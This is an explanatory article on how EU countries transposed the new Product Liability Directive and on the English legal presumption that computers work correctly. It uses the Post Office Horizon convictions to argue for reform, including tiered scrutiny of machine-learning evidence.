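In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had finished transposing the directive. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany finished on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had still not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, although its government said it would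 meet the deadline.

National laws still differ, even though the directive was meant to make them uniform. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which the directive permits. Reed Smith says that Finland and Sweden plan to presume a defect even when proof is less than "excessively" difficult, and that courts may have to decide whether the two countries can do this. In Germany, courts can also order suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence. This could matter when a company has built its product on another company's model, though courts do not presume a defect if a supplier fails to disclose evidence.

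These rules do not apply in Great Britain. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products there too. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### The Post Office and the computer that was always right

The Law Commission's earlier advice on computers turned out less well. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. A prosecution could fail on a technicality under this rule. The Commission recommended repealing it in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Post Office had wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors.

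Since then courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall Horizon showed, but bugs in the system could create shortfalls. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could let staff record the same transfer of cash twice, so that money seemed to be missing.

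According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of data from the Horizon computer system. That is more than 50 a year, compared with about 8 a year over the previous 11 years, and most of those earlier convictions came after Horizon was first used in 1996. The increase could have alerted someone to a possible fault in the system.

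The presumption also involves a statistical mistake. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce accounts once a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters cause another 12 by stealing, half the people the software implicates are innocent. A court needs to know how often the software is right when it shows a shortfall, which cannot be worked out from its general reliability alone.

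To rebut the presumption that Horizon was working properly, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a malfunction, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. In 2019 a High Court judge who had heard detailed evidence about the bugs found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Parliament passed an Act quashing subpostmasters' convictions in May 2024. The new European directive takes nearly the opposite approach in civil cases, since a manufacturer that withholds its records may face a presumption that its product is defective.

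When the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025, it partly defended the presumption that computers work correctly. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and doubted that changing the presumption would have given anyone more protection. The Ministry is right that no rule of evidence stops a determined prosecutor from concealing documents, and some of the convictions date from before the repeal of the rule that required proof that a computer was working. But the Post Office would have found it harder to keep the error records out of court if it had been required to prove that Horizon was working.

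The Ministry also worries about delays if prosecutors have to prove that every phone and camera works. One answer is to match the scrutiny to the technology. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the Ministry, proposed three tiers, ranging from complex probabilistic systems to regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The project would also shift the burden of proof to the prosecution. This makes sense for machine learning, because a defendant who could hardly find a fault in an accounting program has even less chance of finding one in a model's millions of trained parameters.

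The courts' own software has since given reformers another argument. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes revelations that the courts and tribunals service covered up a bug that made evidence vanish or seem to vanish. The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords discussed it while debating the Victims and Courts Bill. A speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) complained that "the absurdity" remained in place, and the minister was asked to pursue the matter in the procedural rules for civil as well as criminal courts.
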